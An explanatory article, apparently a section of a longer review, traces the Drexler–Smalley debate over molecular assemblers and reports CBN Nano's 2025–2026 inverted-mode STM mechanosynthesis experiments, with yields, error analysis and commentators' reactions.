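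Even one material may require many different operations. Jones pointed out that a bond at a step or an edge behaves differently from one on a flat surface, so a movement that works in one place may fail in another. Phoenix expected that a few tools, brought in along different paths, would cover all the cases.

The little evidence available in 2005 gave reason for caution. Freitas and Merkle had simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond, and about 20% of attempts gave the intended product. At that rate, ten placements in a row would succeed about once in ten million tries. An assembler could repeat a failed attempt, but only if the failure left the tool and the surface unharmed. Moriarty pointed out that the carbon pair might bond the wrong way or stick to the tool. Phoenix said that Drexler had since found a tool that would release its carbon reliably.

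Ian Ollmann, another commenter, reached a similar position from the experience of organic chemists. He argued that half-finished molecules fall apart, some positions are too crowded to reach, and a machine may not detect a failed step. He had "no doubt" that specialised structures could carry out specific reactions after a great deal of work, but thought it unreasonable to expect an endless supply of such structures. This is a milder form of the short-list argument in Smalley's closing letter of 2003.

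This argument is strongest against the broadest claims for assemblers. Moriarty quoted a web page on which Merkle and Freitas proposed to arrange elements "drawn from the entire periodic table". He called Drexler's choice of material in *Nanosystems* "careful and clever", but could not see why the same schemes should work for practically every other element. Drexler had denied that assemblers could build everything, and most of Moriarty's criticism would not apply to an assembler that made only diamond. Such an assembler would also be less useful because, as Jones noted, diamond is a poor material for solar cells and may not suit the human body.

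### The National Research Council's review

The US Congress had asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together by themselves, could be used for manufacturing. The National Research Council committee that wrote *A Matter of Size* (2006) chose to consider machines that build with molecular precision too. The report's chapter on these machines cites three of Drexler's works and none of Smalley's. The committee also described the proposal as Drexler did, with the reacting molecules attached to larger "handles" that a machine can move.

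The committee found no law of physics that would rule out molecular assemblers, and noted that scanning probes had already carried out some reactions at chosen sites. But a factory would need a very low error rate, high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency, and experiments had not yet demonstrated many of the underlying ideas. Smalley had been sure that the list of reliable reactions was very short, but the committee concluded that the range of possible reactions, among other things, "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments to test the models.

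### Impossible or impractical

Moriarty wrote that he and Jones agreed that *Nanosystems* contains nothing contrary to basic physical law, so for both of them Smalley's objection failed as a proof of impossibility. The two physicists were much more critical of Drexler on whether assemblers are a practical goal.

In 2005 Jones listed six tasks for supporters of assemblers, including realistic simulations of heat and friction, an atom-by-atom model of Drexler's motor and a credible plan for building the first machine. In an interview years later, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, he saw little progress on these tasks. Work on the simulations seemed to have stopped around 2008. He had come to believe that shrinking mechanical engineering to the size of atoms would be "very much more difficult than many of Drexler's followers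 think".

Specialists also disagreed about where to begin. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists Drexler and Jones among those who thought soft, biological-style molecules were the more promising start, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the hard route, which uses scanning probes. Moriarty won funding to try mechanosynthesis, and IEEE Spectrum reported that his work was going badly with diamond and better with silicon. He still thought it was a mistake to believe that machines could build large objects atom by atom from any material, but he hoped that by 2040 a computer would be able to build nanostructures without a human operator.

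## Experiments that build with a single tool, 1999 to 2026

In 1999, two years before Smalley's *Scientific American* article, Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used a single STM tip to make a chosen chemical bond. They picked up a carbon monoxide molecule from a cold silver surface, carried it to an iron atom and bonded it there, then added a second molecule to the same atom. It was a fairly easy case, because an iron atom lying on silver has few neighbours that might react instead, and Ho and Lee used voltage as well as position to move the molecule.

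In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used an STM tip to carry out every step of a reaction that joined two molecules on a metal surface. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues pulled a chosen atom out of a silicon surface by mechanical contact alone. But operators seldom knew exactly which atoms were at the end of their tips, which was the problem Moriarty had stressed.

### The microscope turned upside down

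The experiments that bear most directly on Smalley's objection come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. It began as Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on Somewhereville, the blog of CBN Nano's computational chemist Damian Allis. Drexler's allies Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of the company's three main papers on the method. In *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, also on the blog, Allis recalls that the small group working on diamond mechanosynthesis stopped publishing papers in 2011 and filed patents instead. CBN Nano published its first experimental paper on molecular tools in August 2025.

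Four months later, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) described a way round the problem of the unknown tip. An ordinary STM moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. In the inverted version, the moving part is a silicon chip with a flat crystal terrace, tens of nanometres across, at its apex. The sharp points are upright molecules scattered over a second silicon surface below. When the chip passes over one of these molecules, the current between them produces an image of the chip. Each molecule acts as both the probe and the tool, and the chip is the workpiece.

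The tool molecule has about fifty atoms. Its body is a small, rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom at the top. Three flexible legs attach the cage to the lower surface, and a pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium towards the chip. An iodine atom caps the pair and keeps it from reacting too early.

A reaction takes five steps:

1. The operator finds an upright molecule by the image it produces and chooses a target on the chip.
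2. A voltage of about 4 volts knocks off the iodine. The carbon atom underneath now has an unpaired electron, which makes it very reactive, and a jump in the height of the image confirms the change.
3. The operator aligns the molecule with the target, using the regular rows of silicon atoms as a grid, and sets the voltage to zero so that no current flows.
4. The chip moves towards the molecule by a set distance and withdraws, and the operator takes another image. If nothing has changed, the next approach goes 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper, about a third of the length of a carbon-carbon bond.
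5. After a reaction, the operator moves the chip over a fresh molecule and images the site again to check the product. The fresh molecule can then serve as the next tool.

### Pulling off one hydrogen atom

Barrera and colleagues first tried the method on abstraction. They coated the chip with hydrogen and used the tool to pull off single atoms. The tool removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, but it was the intended atom in only 20 of them. In the other trial the tool apparently broke, and the next approach stripped hydrogen from a large area. When the team removed a second atom near the first, the tool took one hydrogen in all 24 trials and the right one in 21. Smalley had asked for only the desired product, so by his standard the yield of the first step was 71% (20 of 28), compared with 96% if removing any single atom counts.

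This reaction also helps to answer the objection in Smalley's closing letter, that an arm with a few directions of movement cannot follow a reaction coordinate through many dimensions. The hydrogen atom sits between a silicon atom on the chip and a carbon atom on the tool. The microscope sets the separation *z* between those two atoms, and so, to a good approximation, the sum of the hydrogen's distances from them:

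d(Si–H) + d(H–C) = *z*

When the gap *z* is large, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts (eV) keeps the hydrogen on the silicon. The experiment ran at 4.4 kelvins, where the thermal energy kT is only about 0.0004 eV, so heat would practically never carry the atom across. As the gap narrows, the barrier shrinks and then disappears. The hydrogen moves to the carbon, where its energy is about 2 eV lower, and stays there when the tool withdraws. Smalley was right that the atoms follow a path through many dimensions, but the operator changes only *z*, and the atoms' other coordinates adjust without being controlled.

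### Placing pairs of carbon atoms

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (May 2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported using the same tool for donation. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the coated chip with voltage pulses. This left two silicon atoms with dangling bonds on either side of a groove, while the surrounding silicon kept its hydrogen.

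According to the team's simulation, the tool's outer carbon atom bonds to one of the two silicon atoms. As the tool withdraws, the strain breaks the bond between the carbon pair and the germanium. The loose end of the pair then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.

For this to work, the tool has to release the carbon pair, which Smalley argued in his "sticky fingers" objection would often be impossible. The germanium-carbon bond, which holds the pair to the tool, nearly always breaks first, but bond strengths alone do not explain why. A calculation on small model molecules put that bond at 5.200 eV and the silicon-carbon bond at 5.139 eV. These figures suggest that the pair should, if anything, stay on the tool, so a designer could not have relied on them to predict the release.

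Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair to one already on the surface, which produced a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. Their most complicated sequence built two such chains side by side in four placements:

| Placement | Successes | Attempts | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair | 184 | 197 | 93% |
| Second pair beside the first | 71 | 73 | 97% |
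| Extending one pair to four carbons | 45 | 49 | 92% |
| Extending the other pair to four carbons | 27 | 32 | 84% |

In nine of the 24 failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surrounding surface, which is the kind of wrong reaction Smalley feared. The last placement had the lowest yield, possibly because the tool or the new chain can bond to the finished chain next to it. But 32 attempts are too few to be sure of a real decline, since the true yield could be anywhere from 68% to 93%.

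The team identified its products by comparing STM images with simulated ones. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026), by Oliver MacLean and colleagues at the same company, further supports the identification of the carbon pair. MacLean's team made carbon pairs on silicon by a different route, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules. The identification of the four-carbon chain is less certain because its simulated image contains a detail that the real image lacks. Cowie and colleagues attribute the difference to limited resolution.

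### Bare silicon and a redesigned tool

The same tool did much worse on silicon without a hydrogen coating. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the tool donated its carbon pair in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many of the other attempts, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The donated pairs also settled in three different arrangements, so the yield of any particular arrangement was lower than 54%. The team could aim for a specific structure only if building it took about five reactions or fewer. Even at 54% each, all five reactions would succeed only about once in 22 tries.

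These results support Smalley's warning about wrong reactions. On bare silicon, every surface atom has a dangling bond and can react, but on the coated chip, only the two silicon atoms that the team had uncovered could readily bond. The hydrogen coating therefore prevented most of the errors without any extra fingers.

Blue and colleagues also redesigned the tool specifically to remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly (5.488 eV against 5.213 eV in their calculation), and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvins and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvins, and it never left its carbon behind. The team credits the improvement to replacing the single atom, but it changed the legs at the same time, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

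Every attempt to remove a silicon atom succeeded, though a run of 100 successes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Sometimes an attempt also dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed loose on the surface, and the operators had to remove it in a further step. With this simple form of error correction, they cut an L shape about ten atoms in size.

### Five atoms and one finger

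When the tool leaves a carbon pair on the coated chip, at least five atoms change their bonds: the germanium, the two carbons and the two silicons. Five is the low end of the range Smalley gave in 2001, and by his reasoning the reaction needs at least five fingers. Cowie and colleagues used one tool and got the intended product 93% of the time. Smalley had called the need for more fingers fundamental, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. Ordinary bonds held the neighbouring atoms in place, as Drexler had argued they would.

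The experiments also count against Smalley's later claim that a selective tool would have to be a large group of atoms, much like an enzyme, and would need a liquid. This tool works in a vacuum and has about fifty atoms, while enzymes typically have thousands.

Smalley's "short list" argument holds up rather better, because the list of demonstrated reactions is still short. The company's tools can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, and add a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair. To make these reactions reliable, the team had to prepare the surface or redesign the tool. Carbon and silicon are among the few elements that Jones had considered suitable, so the results do little to test Moriarty's doubts about the rest of the periodic table.

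### How the errors add up

For the four placements in the table, the chance that every step works is

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

So about 70% of attempts to build the two chains from start to finish should succeed, provided that the failures are independent and the operators have prepared the sites correctly. At 93% per step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed only about once in 1,400 tries (0.93<sup>100</sup>). If a machine placed the million atoms of the hypothetical assembler in *Engines of Creation* two at a time, about 35,000 of its half a million placements would fail.

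These figures assume that nobody corrects mistakes. The operator can see most of these mistakes, because each approach ends with a new image. If the operator could repair nine failures out of ten, the effective yield per step would rise from 93% to 99.3%, and 100 steps would succeed about half the time. It is unknown whether repairs can work that often. Blue and colleagues removed loose silicon atoms, but a misplaced carbon pair is bonded to the surface and may be harder to remove.

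### The conditions of the experiments

All of these reactions took place in an ultra-high vacuum. The carbon donations also required cooling with liquid helium to about 4 kelvins (−269 °C), and only the removal of silicon has worked at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Cold makes aiming easier because it reduces the tool's thermal trembling. By the formula used earlier, a tool with a stiffness of 10 N/m strays by about 0.0025 nanometres at 4.4 kelvins, an eighth of the figure at room temperature. Cold also helps the products last. The carbon pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvins, but they were not tested at higher temperatures.

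The process is also slow and small in scale. Each molecule can donate its carbon pair only once, so the operator then has to find another among those scattered at random on the lower surface. The longest carbon chain has four atoms, and nobody has yet used the method to build diamond, the material that Drexler and his allies studied most.

All the results with the inverted microscope come from one company, which hopes to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues disclose that they have filed patents, and they have not released their underlying data because the company considers it intellectual property. It would therefore be especially valuable for an independent laboratory to repeat the work.

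### Reactions to the results

The most confident reactions have come from people with a stake in the work. Allis, a co-author of all three papers, had worked on the theory for more than 22 years. In a post quoted by Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026), he wrote that only a laboratory demonstration could ever have settled the controversy over feasibility, and that the controversy "may have found its end". In *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, Wang estimated that the company had met 60% to 70% of the early requirements in a published roadmap for such tools, and listed work on diamond surfaces among the weaker points. He did not explain how he reached the percentage, and he disclosed that he was one of the first investors in Nanofactory.

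Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* applies the results to Smalley's objection and concludes that in these limited systems fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". Biostasis is a cryonics publication, interested in the subject because molecular machines might one day repair frozen patients. The article is nevertheless careful to note that the experiments do not amount to an assembler, and it leaves open whether anyone can reload the tools, build three-dimensional structures and repeat the results independently. It also mentions conference abstracts on the company's next step, placing carbon groups that carry hydrogen. Some of these groups have two different ends, so the tool would have to control which way round they go.

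Outsiders were more reserved. In *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, the technology writer Posch (2026) thought the work brought molecular assemblers a step closer but had not produced one. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, gene-h (2026) called the demonstration very basic but important, because many people had doubted that the process was possible. Another user thought it might remain "a parlor trick forever" or turn out to be the first working tooltip for Drexler's arm. The Hacker News comments are brief and pseudonymous, and they carry less weight than a detailed criticism from a surface scientist would.

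Two users in the same thread agreed that the method would need many more tools. jeremybarton, apparently the co-author Jeremy Barton, wrote that the question of whether position can control a reaction was now closed, and that the next problem was to build a great many manipulators. A more sceptical user, adrian_b, called the work "pure research" and put any practical use more than a decade away. This user argued that making a material in quantity would require billions of such tools working at the same time, and that microscope probes cannot be multiplied on that scale.
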